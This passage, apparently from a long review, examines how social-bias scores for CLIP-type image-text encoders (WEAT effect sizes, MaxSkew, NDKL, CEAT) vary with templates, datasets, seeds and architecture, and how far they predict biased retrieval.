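Eight of the nine dataset families differed significantly from Conceptual 12M at the 0.01 level; the exception was YFCC15M. No architecture family had a significant effect at that level, and neither did parameter count (coefficient 0.010, p = 0.59) or dataset size (coefficient 0.062, p = 0.037).

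The dataset size result depends on the strict threshold, since its p-value of 0.037 would be significant at the more common 0.05 level. Dataset size is also hard to separate from dataset family. For example, every model trained on OpenAI's data learned from the same 400 million pairs. Berg and colleagues had reported less gender bias with larger training sets, but they compared only nine encoders, used ranking measures, and changed the source of the data along with its size.

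The dataset effect is also mostly a difference between Conceptual 12M and the large web datasets, and perhaps between DFN and the rest. Apart from those for DFN and YFCC15M, the seven other dataset coefficients in the regression lie between 0.314 and 0.399, each with a standard error of about 0.1. The regression therefore gives little reason to expect different scores from models trained on OpenAI's data and models trained on LAION.

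Eight of the 26 tests concern flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, so a higher score does not necessarily mean more social bias. Models that performed better on other tasks had higher scores on these tests. Some of the gap between Conceptual 12M and the larger datasets may therefore reflect how well the models had learned ordinary associations. The confidence intervals may be too narrow, because the regression does not account for each model contributing 26 related scores.

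Ghate and colleagues argue that filtering data to improve performance tends to increase bias, and the DFN result is consistent with this. But DataComp, which was also filtered from CommonPool, has a coefficient of 0.360, slightly below CommonPool's 0.399. The comparison is imperfect because Ghate and colleagues also count some versions of CommonPool as filtered, but it suggests that the effect depends on how the data is filtered.

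### Better stimuli and different formats

Some of the variation in scores came from the words and pictures in the tests. The variance of all the effect sizes was 0.62 with the pleasant and unpleasant stimuli from earlier studies. When Ghate and colleagues replaced these with 25 words and 25 pictures of each kind, chosen by human ratings of pleasantness, the variance fell to 0.59, a reduction of 4.8%.

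The variance fell by 34% in the text-only tests (about 19% in standard deviation), much more than in the other formats. The old word lists seem to have added a lot of noise to the text-only tests.

The spread within each topic is a better guide to unreliability than the overall variance, which also includes differences between topics that ought to differ. Flowers, for example, should score higher than age groups.

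| Topic | Mean effect size | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruments and weapons | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| Flowers and insects | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Gender | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Race | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Age | 0.01 | 0.74 |

Scores for flowers varied about as much as scores for gender, so it is their higher mean that keeps their sign stable.

The average for age is almost zero because opposite results cancel out. In the text-only tests, young people were closer to pleasant concepts. When pictures represented the age groups, older people were closer, whether the concepts appeared as pictures or as words.

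This reversal may not be an error, because the text and image tests may measure different associations. The text tests represent age with first names, and the image tests use photographs. Ghate and colleagues suggest that names typical of older people are rarer, so the models may represent them less accurately, and that photographs contain more information about age. A photograph can also include a smile or a pleasant background.

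For race, the average was positive in three formats but negative when pictures of people were compared with words. *ML-EAT* found that a template reversed the race score in that same format.

### Why architecture can still change a score

Berg and colleagues described WEAT as too sensitive to changes in architecture, whereas the study of 131 models found no significant architecture effect. Both can be right, because the study's regression estimates an average effect. If ResNets score above Vision Transformers about as often as below them, the average difference is close to zero even if individual models differ widely.

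The scores varied widely around the regression's predictions, with a remaining variance of 0.195, or a standard deviation of about 0.44. Suppose two encoders both have a predicted gender score of 0.36, and their actual scores vary around it independently in a bell curve with that standard deviation. Their scores would have opposite signs about a third of the time. This estimate is rough because the remaining variance also includes differences between tests on the same topic and may differ by topic.

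The regression could also miss consistent effects of architecture. If an architecture raised gender scores by 0.3 and lowered age scores by 0.3, these effects would cancel because the regression estimates a single architecture effect across all topics. Grouping architectures into families also hides differences within a family, such as the different patch sizes of ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) studied a different kind of bias and also found a small average effect but large individual changes. The paper reports 26 comparisons in which only the size of the Vision Transformer changed. Each comparison used accuracy on the group of pictures that a model classified worst.

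Using a larger model lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 percentage points in recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with 10 increases and 16 decreases. The average drop was 4.2 points in classifying cars against misleading backgrounds. But in one series of SigLIP 2 models, accuracy fell from 82% to 34% and then rose to 50% as the models grew.

Across all 194 models in that study, those with larger training sets tended to do better on their worst group, with rank correlations of 0.57 for hair and 0.41 for cars. This is consistent with the weak effect of dataset size on association scores, because a model can classify blond men more accurately while linking women more closely with pleasant words.

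### When a larger encoder has opposite effects

The effect of encoder size may depend on the training data. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared ViT-B/32 with the larger ViT-L/14 in OpenAI's CLIP and in OpenCLIP models trained on 400 million or 2 billion LAION image-text pairs. They used portraits from FairFace and photographs of people in everyday scenes from PATA.

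Their models chose the best-fitting label for each picture. The researchers recorded how often men and women received labels related to crime, to negative communion (such as "dishonest") and to negative agency (such as "powerless"). The bias score is the relative gap between the two groups' rates. If 12% of one group and 8% of the other receive a crime label, the score is 0.50.

The table averages their published gender scores over the three kinds of label.

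| Training data | Photographs | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | FairFace | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | PATA | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| LAION, 400 million pairs | FairFace | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| LAION, 400 million pairs | PATA | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | FairFace | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | PATA | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The larger encoder had a smaller gender gap in OpenAI's CLIP and usually a larger one in OpenCLIP. The exception was OpenCLIP trained on 2 billion LAION pairs and tested on PATA photographs, so the direction of the size effect depends on the pictures as well as the model.

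Most of the improvement in OpenAI's CLIP came from crime labels. On FairFace, the crime score fell from 1.19 to 0.23, while the communion and agency scores rose slightly.

Relative gaps can also exaggerate differences when labels are rare. For the OpenCLIP models trained on 400 million pairs, the crime score on FairFace rose from 0.45 for the smaller model to 2.18 for the larger one. The smaller model gave a crime label to 6% of faces and the larger one to 3%, so with equal numbers of men and women, the gap grew only from about 2 percentage points to about 3.

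Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that the source of the training data matters most. They write in their abstract that LAION data improved gender fairness, but in their results section they describe OpenCLIP as more gender-biased. In their table, OpenCLIP is more gender-biased in three of the four comparisons between models of the same size trained on 400 million pairs. The exception is ViT-B/32 on FairFace. These comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of the data, because the models came from separate training runs.

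### What training captions can explain

LAION-400M is public, so researchers can compare the associations of a model trained on it with the data itself. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender of almost 200 million people in its pictures. For each of 2,261 social roles and occupations, such as "sailor", they found the pictures whose captions contained the word, kept those that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women.

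They compared these shares with single-category association scores from a ViT-B/32 model trained on the same data. A straight-line fit explained 71% of the variance in the scores when the images of men and women were photographs from LAION-400M. It explained 57% and 64% with the other two image collections, one of which was the synthetic faces from CausalFace. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models.

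Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that 60–70% of gender bias can be predicted from the data. The figure describes differences between words in one model, such as why "sailor" has a more male score than "nurse". It does not mean that training data explains 60–70% of the differences between encoders. A good fit also doesn't guarantee that each score has the right sign, because moving every word's score towards men by the same amount would leave the fit unchanged but change the sign of some scores.

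The fit was weaker for a list with more general words, including adjectives, perhaps because such words often appear in captions that aren't about people. Pleasant and unpleasant words are also like this, so simple counts may predict WEAT scores less well than they predict results for occupations.

The captions may explain the usual direction of the gender score. Among captions with a positive or negative tone, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% of those for pictures of women. A model that learned this pattern would place women closer to pleasant words, as most models in the larger study did. Nobody has tested that link by changing the captions and retraining the model.

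### Which differences between encoders are real

Running an association test twice on one encoder with the same prompts and photographs gives the same effect size d. If two encoders give different values of d on identical inputs, then their embeddings differ. The difference in d may still disappear with another prompt template or face dataset. Even if it persists, it may come from the random training seed rather than the encoder's architecture, size or training data.

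Changing only the random seed used in training can reverse a text model's association scores. Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, trained five copies of BERT in each of two sizes, changing only the seed within each size. On some SEAT tests, same-size copies had effect sizes with opposite signs, although they performed about equally well on ordinary language tasks. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) concludes that a score that varies this much reflects the seed more than the model design or the training text.

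Copies of a model trained from different random seeds can differ in bias by more than measurement noise would explain, even when they have the same design and data. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) measured gender bias in how such copies of BERT interpreted pronouns, with five further training runs for each copy. The copies' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with an expected 0.05 if the original seed had made no difference.

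Scores averaged over many kinds of bias are steadier than scores for a single kind. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), changing a language model's seed moved its overall score on one benchmark by 3.94 percentage points, but its score for bias about physical appearance by 19.44.

CLIP may be less sensitive to seeds than BERT because its training directly controls the similarities that the test uses. Aribandi and colleagues attribute BERT's instability partly to the lack of such control. But the CLIP comparisons described here did not isolate the effect of the seed. Ghate and colleagues removed two models that matched others in architecture, dataset and number of training samples, although comparing those pairs could have given a first indication of how much separate training runs differ.

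Differences between random seeds affect the averages in the 131-model study less than they affect a comparison of two encoders, because they partly cancel when several models share a dataset. The study's dataset coefficients are therefore better evidence about training data than a difference between one LAION model and one OpenAI model.

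## Whether ranking measures are steadier and what predicts biased retrieval

When WEAT gave scores of both signs, Berg and colleagues switched to two measures based only on search results. Sahin Geyik, Stuart Ambler and Krishnaram Kenthapadi proposed both in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) to check whether LinkedIn's lists of job candidates favoured one group. To apply them to CLIP, a researcher searches a set of face photographs with a query such as "a photo of a smart person" and counts how many people from each group appear near the top.

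### How the ranking measures work

Skew@k compares a group's share of the top k results with the share it ought to have:

$$\text{Skew}_A@k = \ln\frac{p_A}{q_A}$$

Here p<sub>A</sub> is the actual share of group A and q<sub>A</sub> is the desired share. A positive skew means that the group appears more often than it should. MaxSkew@k is the largest skew of any group:

$$\text{MaxSkew}@k = \max_A\,\text{Skew}_A@k$$

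Suppose that 60% of the top 1,000 faces are men and the desired share for each gender is half. The skew is ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 for men and ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 for women. MaxSkew is the larger of the two values, 0.18. It would also be 0.18 if 60% were women.

The highest possible MaxSkew depends on the number of groups. With equal desired shares, it is ln 2 (0.69) for two groups and ln 7 (1.95) for FairFace's seven ethnic groups. Berg and colleagues describe CLIP's racial bias on FairFace as more than twice its gender bias, because the MaxSkew scores were 0.549 and 0.233. As a fraction of the maximum, though, the racial score is slightly lower (28% against 34%).

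MaxSkew also depends on k. The second measure, normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL), avoids this choice by using every cutoff in a list of N images:

$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\sum_A p_{A,i}\,\ln\frac{p_{A,i}}{q_A}, \qquad Z=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

The inner sum is the KL-divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It averages the groups' skews in the top i results, weighted by each group's actual share of those results, and comes to 0.02 for a 60–40 split. The logarithm outside the sum gives early cutoffs more weight.

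NDKL is harder to interpret than MaxSkew. The first image always belongs to one group, so with two groups the first term is ln 2 however fair the ranking is. No term can be negative, so imbalances in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey, adds that if a group is scarce at the top, over-representing it further down makes NDKL worse. This is true only if the group's running share overshoots the desired one. If a list has ten men followed by ten women, the women's running share rises to half, and the terms shrink as it rises.

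### What the missing sign hides

Ranking measures describe something a user of image search could see. "Six hundred of the first thousand faces are men" is easier to understand than "d is 0.8". Ranking measures also don't divide by the small variation among prompts, a step that can turn a tiny gap into a large d.

Berg and colleagues add that MaxSkew and NDKL were consistent across encoders, datasets and small changes of wording. Part of that consistency comes from how the measures are defined. MaxSkew can't fall below zero, because at least one group always gets its desired share or more. If one template returns 60% men and another returns 60% women, the score is 0.18 both times, although the bias has reversed. WEAT would look steadier too if researchers reported it without its sign. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that NDKL can't distinguish between opposite biases, and neither can MaxSkew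 when the desired shares are equal.

The size of the score is a fairer test, and it stays about the same across encoders, at least on FairFace. Gender MaxSkew@1000 was 0.185 for ViT-B/32, 0.197 for RN50, 0.202 for ViT-L/14 and 0.233 for ViT-B/16. If the desired share is half, these scores correspond to 60% to 63% of the top faces being the same gender. Adding five encoders trained on other data raised the highest score only to 0.292.

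MaxSkew@1000 varies widely across datasets. ViT-B/16 scored 0.233 on FairFace, nearly seven times its score of 0.034 on UTKFace. The UTKFace score is only slightly above the average of about 0.025 expected by chance if the ranking were unrelated to gender and the dataset had equal numbers of men and women.

Debiasing can also improve one of the two ranking measures while worsening the other. After Berg and colleagues debiased CLIP using FairFace, its MaxSkew on UTKFace fell by 37% while its NDKL rose by 17%. They suggest that UTKFace's narrower range of facial expressions may be responsible. Noise is at least as plausible an explanation, because MaxSkew was already close to the chance level before debiasing.

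### Two papers that rank the datasets differently

Hausladen and colleagues also computed both measures for gender on both datasets, and found the larger bias on UTKFace.

| | Berg and colleagues, MaxSkew | Berg and colleagues, NDKL | Hausladen and colleagues, MaxSkew | Hausladen and colleagues, NDKL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairFace | 0.233 | 0.103 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| UTKFace | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

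In each paper the two measures agree on which dataset shows more bias, so the conflict doesn't come from choosing one measure over the other. But the papers differ in several other ways:

- Berg and colleagues used ViT-B/16, and Hausladen and colleagues used ViT-B/32.
- The adjectives and templates were different.
- Berg and colleagues used FairFace's validation set and all of UTKFace, while Hausladen and colleagues kept only adults from three racial groups.
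- The desired shares may have differed.

The encoder probably explains little of the FairFace difference, since ViT-B/32 scored 0.185 on FairFace in the first paper, well above 0.12. The desired share can't explain much of the UTKFace difference either. Hausladen and colleagues' separate skews for men and women are consistent with a desired share of about half. If Berg and colleagues had instead used the dataset's own proportions, and 52% of its faces were men, the score would have moved by about 0.04 at most, but the two UTKFace scores differ by more than 0.2.

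The number of photographs also affects MaxSkew@1000, but it does not explain the discrepancy. The top 1,000 are a more select group in a large collection than in a small one, which exaggerates any difference between men and women. Suppose that women's similarity to a query averages 0.2 standard deviations higher than men's, and that both follow a bell curve. MaxSkew@1000 would be about 0.16 with 11,000 photographs, roughly the size of FairFace's validation set, and about 0.21 with the 38,744 FairFace photographs that Hausladen and colleagues used. This effect would make FairFace look less biased in the first paper than in the second, the opposite of what happened.

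The remaining possible explanations are the words, the templates and the choice of people. The people's ages could matter, though neither paper tests this. The full UTKFace collection includes many babies and young children, whose gender is often hard to see. If they ranked highly for words like "good" or "honest", the top 1,000 could be close to balanced by gender. A reader of the first paper would conclude that CLIP's gender bias hardly appears on UTKFace, while a reader of the second would conclude that it is strongest there.

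### What happens when the sign is put back

Hausladen and colleagues also report the ordinary Skew, which keeps its sign. Women's average skew was 0.13 on the synthetic faces, 0.10 on FairFace and 0.26 on UTKFace, almost the same as the MaxSkew scores of 0.13, 0.12 and 0.26. The two averages can be this close only if women were over-represented for most of the traits, including unfavourable ones. The UTKFace values, −0.35 for men and 0.26 for women, correspond to roughly 35% men and 65% women in the top 1,000, though Hausladen and colleagues write that the values for men and women hover near zero and imply no significant bias.

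A ranking score therefore includes any general tendency for women's faces to match sentences about people, most of which cancels in WEAT. This makes MaxSkew much closer to the single-category association score. Under the same bell-curve assumption, Hausladen and colleagues' single-category gender scores of −0.11, −0.08 and −0.36 predict MaxSkew values of about 0.10, 0.09 and 0.29 for collections of their size. The published values are 0.13, 0.12 and 0.26. Here the ranking measure seems to add little information beyond the association score, though it is easier to picture.

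For race, the signed score reversed. The average skew for White faces was −0.63 on the synthetic faces, 0.00 on FairFace and 0.13 on UTKFace. This may reflect the make-up of the collections as much as the model. UTKFace has more White faces than Black or Asian ones, so if the desired share was a third for each group, the larger number of White faces would itself raise their skew. Whatever the cause, a signed ranking measure can have the same problem that led Berg and colleagues to abandon WEAT.

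### The desired share and the cutoff

Papers that report "skew" do not always calculate it the same way. *SANER* (2024), which proposes a debiasing method for CLIP, sets the same desired share for every group. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) uses each group's share of the dataset. If men make up 60% of both the dataset and the top results, the first convention gives a skew of 0.18 and the second gives zero. The second paper also takes the skew with the largest absolute value, so if the top results from a balanced dataset are 60% men and 40% women, it reports 0.22 (the women's shortfall) instead of 0.18 (the men's excess).

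An equal share suits questions about what users see, while the dataset's share suits questions about what the model adds. Scores that follow different conventions are comparable only if the dataset is balanced.

The cutoff matters for a similar reason. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* suggests k = 25 for a search engine that shows 25 results per page. At that cutoff, a ranking unrelated to gender would still have an average MaxSkew of about 0.14, compared with 0.025 at k = 1,000. Scores are much steadier at the larger cutoff, but few people look at a thousand search results, so the claim that MaxSkew measures what a user sees is weaker there.

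In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, blurring the image backgrounds shifted MaxSkew@1000 scores and, on one collection, changed how the CLIP-type models ranked from least to most biased.

The measures remain popular despite these weaknesses. Girrbach and colleagues list six papers from 2023 to 2025 that adopted MaxSkew, and *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) uses both MaxSkew and NDKL to compare debiasing methods.

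### Association scores and bias in applications

Even a steady score is of little use if it doesn't predict how a system treats people. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT scores for word embeddings predict this. They used two common embedding methods, word2vec and fastText, and trained systems for two tasks. One was coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may fail to link "she" to the farmer. The other was detecting hate speech, in English and Spanish.

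They made the embeddings more or less biased to get a range of WEAT scores. One method removed some stereotypical or counter-stereotypical sentences from the training text. The other moved words closer together or further apart after training. They then trained a new system on each set of embeddings and measured how its precision and recall differed between groups. Precision is the share of the system's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds.

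WEAT did not reliably predict bias in applications, since the two rose and fell together in only a few conditions. For coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec, but there was none with fastText. For recall in English hate speech detection, the correlation was positive when the researchers had altered the embeddings after training and negative when they had altered the training text. In Spanish, there was no overall positive correlation for bias against either women or migrants. The researchers advised testing for bias in the application itself.

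Direct tests are also unstable, however. Swapping an input can reverse a WEAT score, and swapping the embedding method reversed the precision gap in the English hate-speech system. With unmodified fastText embeddings, precision was 10 points higher for abuse aimed at men than for abuse aimed at women. With unmodified word2vec embeddings, it was 4 points lower.

The study doesn't settle the question for CLIP. The systems it tested were trained on new labelled data after receiving the embeddings, which could introduce other biases or remove the effect of those that WEAT measured. In contrast, CLIP's image search involves no further training and ranks pictures by the same cosine similarities that an association test uses.

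### Association scores and retrieval

In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) studied this simpler case in three models and found strong correlations. The models were CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, and Salesforce's BLIP-2. The first author, Kshitish Ghate, also led the study of 131 CLIP models.

One of the experiments used 1,000 photographs of Black women and worked as follows:

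1. For each photograph, the researchers took its average similarity to 25 pleasant sentences minus its average similarity to 25 unpleasant ones, and divided by the standard deviation of all 50 similarities. This is the association score.
2. They had the model retrieve the 500 sentences that best matched the photograph, from a list of about 20,000. Each sentence contained a word that people had rated for pleasantness.
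3. They averaged the ratings of the retrieved words.
4. They calculated the rank correlation between the association scores and the average ratings across the 1,000 photographs.

They repeated this for six groups (Asian, Black and White men and women) and varied it in eight experiments. Half of the experiments used a picture to retrieve text, and half used text to retrieve pictures. Some were baselines that checked, for example, whether pleasant pictures retrieved pleasant words. The table gives the average correlations.

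| Association score and retrieved property | Picture to text | Text to picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline: pleasantness of general pictures or words | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Baseline: group shown or named | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Pleasantness associated with a group's faces or names | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Group associated with pleasant or unpleasant items | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Over all 114 analyses, the average correlation was 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The four experiments on bias average 0.82, so the baselines don't inflate the overall figure. Correlations varied between groups: with text queries, BLIP-2's was 0.86 for White women but only 0.51 for Asian men.

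The faces came from the Chicago Face Database, whose volunteers posed against a white background, and the researchers used only neutral expressions. This removes many of the confounders in FairFace and UTKFace, but most of the images were computer-made blends of two people from the same group. With about 100 original photographs in a group, each one would contribute to about 20 of the 1,000 blends, so the images are far from independent.

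### What the correlation of 0.83 means

A high correlation was likely because the two quantities share most of their inputs. If a photograph is closer to pleasant sentences than to unpleasant ones, pleasant sentences will tend to rank higher when the model retrieves text for it. Both steps also used the same templates. Ghate and colleagues argue that the link isn't trivial, since its strength differs between groups. That is a fair point, but the result is still more a check that two calculations agree than evidence about harm in a real application.

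A more important limit is that each correlation compares items within one group and one model. For example, it shows that among photographs of Black women, those with more pleasant associations retrieve more pleasant words. WEAT's sign depends on the difference between groups, which these correlations don't measure. If a new template made the associations of every photograph of a woman less pleasant by the same small amount, the association score for gender could reverse, but the order of the women's photographs, and therefore the correlation, would stay the same.

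The study does suggest a more charitable reading of the reversals. If association scores and retrieval change together under the same wording, then two templates with opposite scores may really lead to different search results. Each score could be correct for its own template, and it would be a mistake to treat either as a fact about CLIP in general. One could test this by comparing the gap between groups in both measures, one template at a time. Ghate and colleagues averaged their results over six templates, so their published figures can't show whether this happens.

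The link also seems to weaken when developers build CLIP into a larger system. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) attached each of ten CLIP models with similar accuracy to the same language model, then trained the connection so the combined systems could caption pictures and answer questions about them. They compared the bias of the CLIP models with that of the combined systems in 28 ways, some of which used MaxSkew on FairFace as the CLIP score. The strongest correlation was 0.61 (p = 0.06), and none was statistically significant.

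With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. But it provides no evidence that MaxSkew predicts bias beyond search. Ramos and colleagues suggest that training makes the CLIP models more alike by pulling them towards the same language model. The average similarity between the models' embedding spaces rose from 0.940 to 0.994. This fits the results of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, whose systems also went through further training.

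### Unreliable alone, predictive on average

A score that changes with the template can still be predictive once a researcher averages it over many templates. School exams work in a similar way: one question is a poor guide to a student's ability, but fifty questions together may be a good one. Suppose that scores from any two templates have a correlation of r across a set of encoders, and that each template's errors are independent of the others'. The reliability of an average over n templates is then

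$$R_n = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

and the average can't have a correlation above √R<sub>n</sub> with any separately measured outcome. If r is 0.3, the limit is 0.55 for one template and 0.85 for six. A measure that looks hopeless in a single test could therefore predict biased retrieval quite well on average.

If the correlation between templates (r) is 0.05, using six templates raises the limit only to 0.49. Delobelle and colleagues found correlations this weak, and some negative ones, in BERT-style models. None of the CLIP studies discussed here reports this correlation for its models, so it is unclear how many templates would be enough.

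The formula also assumes that errors differ from template to template, which isn't true of errors caused by confounders in the photographs. Those confounders would also distort a ranking score computed from the same photographs, so the two measures could agree closely and both be wrong about the effect of gender.

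## How to report a bias score that depends on its inputs

When a bias score changes with the template or the photographs, the change may be error around one true bias, which averaging would remove. Or the model's bias may really depend on context, in which case averaging discards the finding. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) treat inconsistent scores as a sign of measurement error. In *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, Guo and Caliskan (2020) start from the idea that bias depends on context and try to measure the whole spread of scores.

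How to interpret a change in CLIP's bias score depends on the claim being made. If the claim is that CLIP links pleasant words with men, a reversal after rewording is error, because the claim isn't about any particular wording. If the claim is that a search for "a photo of a kind person" favours men in a particular photo library, a different result for a different query is a separate finding. Similarly, if two face datasets give different scores because women smile more in one of them, the difference is error for a claim about gender but a real effect for a claim about searching those photographs.

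*Undesirable Biases in NLP* approaches the problem through psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures things nobody can observe directly. A bias score is an imperfect measure of a model's bias, just as an IQ test is an imperfect measure of intelligence. When scores fluctuate, the measure may be poor or the bias itself may be unstable, and the scores alone can't show which.

### Reliability and validity

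A measurement is reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when incidental choices change, and valid to the degree that it measures what it is said to measure. A gender score that mostly measured smiling could be very reliable without being a valid measure of gender bias.

Du and colleagues measured three kinds of reliability in word embeddings. They trained embeddings with two algorithms on three collections of text, using 32 random seeds for each combination. They then scored words using 23 gendered pairs, such as "father" and "mother", and three scoring rules.

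- Test-retest reliability is agreement across random seeds. Most words scored above 0.6 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, though very low values were more common when the list included rare words.
- Internal consistency is agreement among the items in one test, such as the eight words that represent "science". It was mostly high.
- Inter-rater consistency is agreement among different judges, and here the three scoring rules played the judges. It was mostly low.

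The low consistency figure for scoring rules needs careful interpretation, because the paper also reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 between pairs of rules. The two results probably measure different things. The consistency figure measures whether the rules agree on how each word's score changes from one gendered pair to the next. Rules could disagree about that and still agree on which words are more male overall.

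*Undesirable Biases in NLP* also objects to calling scoring rules raters. Raters follow shared instructions, but each scoring rule is a separate instrument, so comparing the rules tests convergent validity, meaning whether measures of the same thing agree. The distinction matters in practice because adding words can make an unreliable test more stable, but it can't make two tests agree if they measure different things.

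Comparing CLIP's scores across prompt templates tests parallel-form reliability, which is agreement between versions of a test that are meant to be interchangeable. Comparing WEAT with MaxSkew tests convergent validity, which is agreement between different measures of the same thing. Comparisons across face datasets are harder to classify, because confounders such as smiling are a problem of validity.

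High consistency is also easy to get by using items that are nearly identical. A test made of copies of a single item would be perfectly consistent, and templates that differ only in "photo", "picture" and "image" are nearly copies of one another.

### Drawing contexts from real text

Guo and Caliskan dropped templates altogether. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) measures how an association varies across sentences that people actually wrote:

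1. For each word in a WEAT list, collect random sentences that contain it from 500 million Reddit comments posted in 2014.
2. Run the sentences through a language model and keep the embedding of the word itself in each one.
3. Pick one embedding per word at random and calculate d.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times to get a distribution of effect sizes.
5. Combine them with a random-effects model, a method that medical researchers also use to pool trials whose true effects may differ.

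The combined effect size is a weighted average:

$$\text{CES} = \frac{\sum_i v_i\,d_i}{\sum_i v_i}, \qquad v_i = \frac{1}{V_i + \tau^2}$$

Here d<sub>i</sub> is the effect size from draw i, V<sub>i</sub> is the variance within that draw, and τ² is the variance between draws. Draws with a larger V<sub>i</sub> get less weight.

Guo and Caliskan applied the test to four language models and found a statistically significant combined score for every bias they tested. ELMo had the largest overall bias, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. The size of a bias varied greatly with context.

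The combined score can hide that variation. In a hypothetical case where d averaged 0.02 over 10,000 draws with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average would be only 0.005. The result would be highly significant, yet about 48% of the draws would have the opposite sign. Something like this seems to happen in practice. Husse and Spitz (2022) reran CEAT in *Mind Your Bias* and found that a score of −0.02 for gender and occupations in GPT-2 was significant at the 0.01 level. Only two of their scores were not significant. Both were for gender in BLOOM, a newer language model, and both rounded to zero.

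CEAT already produces the full distribution, so the remedy is to publish it, or at least τ and the share of draws in each direction. The distribution also matters for debiasing, because a method could bring the combined score to zero by balancing strong positive contexts against strong negative ones, without weakening either. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) and *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) both include CEAT among their bias measures.

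Husse and Spitz compared CEAT with three other tests, including SEAT and a variant that uses the word's embedding instead of the whole sentence's. Across eight bias tests, SEAT and this variant correlated at 0.84 in ELMo and −0.44 in BERT. They also traced some odd published results to an error in the original SEAT code, which retrieved the wrong kind of embedding from ELMo. Correcting it moved the gender and career score from −0.38 to 1.38.

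Husse and Spitz describe CEAT as robust, with only marginal differences between their scores and the published ones, but some of the differences were large. In BERT, a score for European American men and African American women fell from 0.98 to 0.54. In GPT-2, the same score changed sign, from −0.19 to 0.48. Husse and Spitz attribute the sign change to compound words, since they had used "fried-chicken" where Guo and Caliskan had shortened it to "chicken".

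CEAT doesn't transfer directly to CLIP, which embeds whole captions rather than single words. If "honest" came from a caption about a courtroom and "cruel" from one about a zoo, the score would partly compare courtrooms with zoos. A tester could put both words into the same real captions, but those captions would again be templates, though more numerous and more natural ones.

### What recent audits let vary

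Another approach keeps the test simple and checks how much the result depends on particular inputs. The main tool is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the data, allowing items to be drawn more than once, and recalculates the result. After the tester repeats this many times, the middle 95% of the results give a confidence interval, which reflects variation only in whatever was resampled.

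Chen and colleagues started with 48 photographs of people at work, eight for each of six occupations. An image generator edited each face into ten versions, covering five racial groups and two genders, while leaving the clothes and background alone. Chat models then chose between two versions of a photograph, or picked a salary band and level of education for a single version. The paper calls each pairing of an occupation with a source photograph a "template", which does not mean a prompt template.

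They ran two checks. In the leave-one-template-out check, they removed one source photograph at a time to see whether the gender gap changed sign. In the bootstrap, they resampled the photographs within each occupation. For the questions about salary and education, the gap kept its sign in the first check for all eight combinations of model and question, but the bootstrap interval excluded zero for only one of them.

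Removing one of 48 photographs leaves 98% of the data, so it can reverse the sign of a bias score only if the score was already close to zero. This check is good for finding a conclusion that depends on a single odd photograph, but passing it is weak evidence that another 48 photographs would give a score with the same sign.

Chen and colleagues also report a measure of how much each group's answers differ from everyone's, and its interval excluded zero in all eight cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, like MaxSkew, the measure can't be negative, and chance alone usually makes it positive.

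Neither check covers the choice of image editor. Remaking 12 of the photographs with a second editor preserved the direction of the gender gap only half the time in three of the six combinations of model and question. Each combination had just six occupations with two photographs each, so noise may explain much of the disagreement. Even so, the paper's summary that the patterns stayed qualitatively consistent is hard to accept.

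In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) varied prompts as well as pictures. They studied SteerViT, a model that highlights the part of a picture that fits a given phrase. They showed it grids of four people and measured whom it highlighted for phrases that nothing in the picture could justify, such as "the thief". On one set of synthetic images, the model highlighted the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for crime words than for occupation words.

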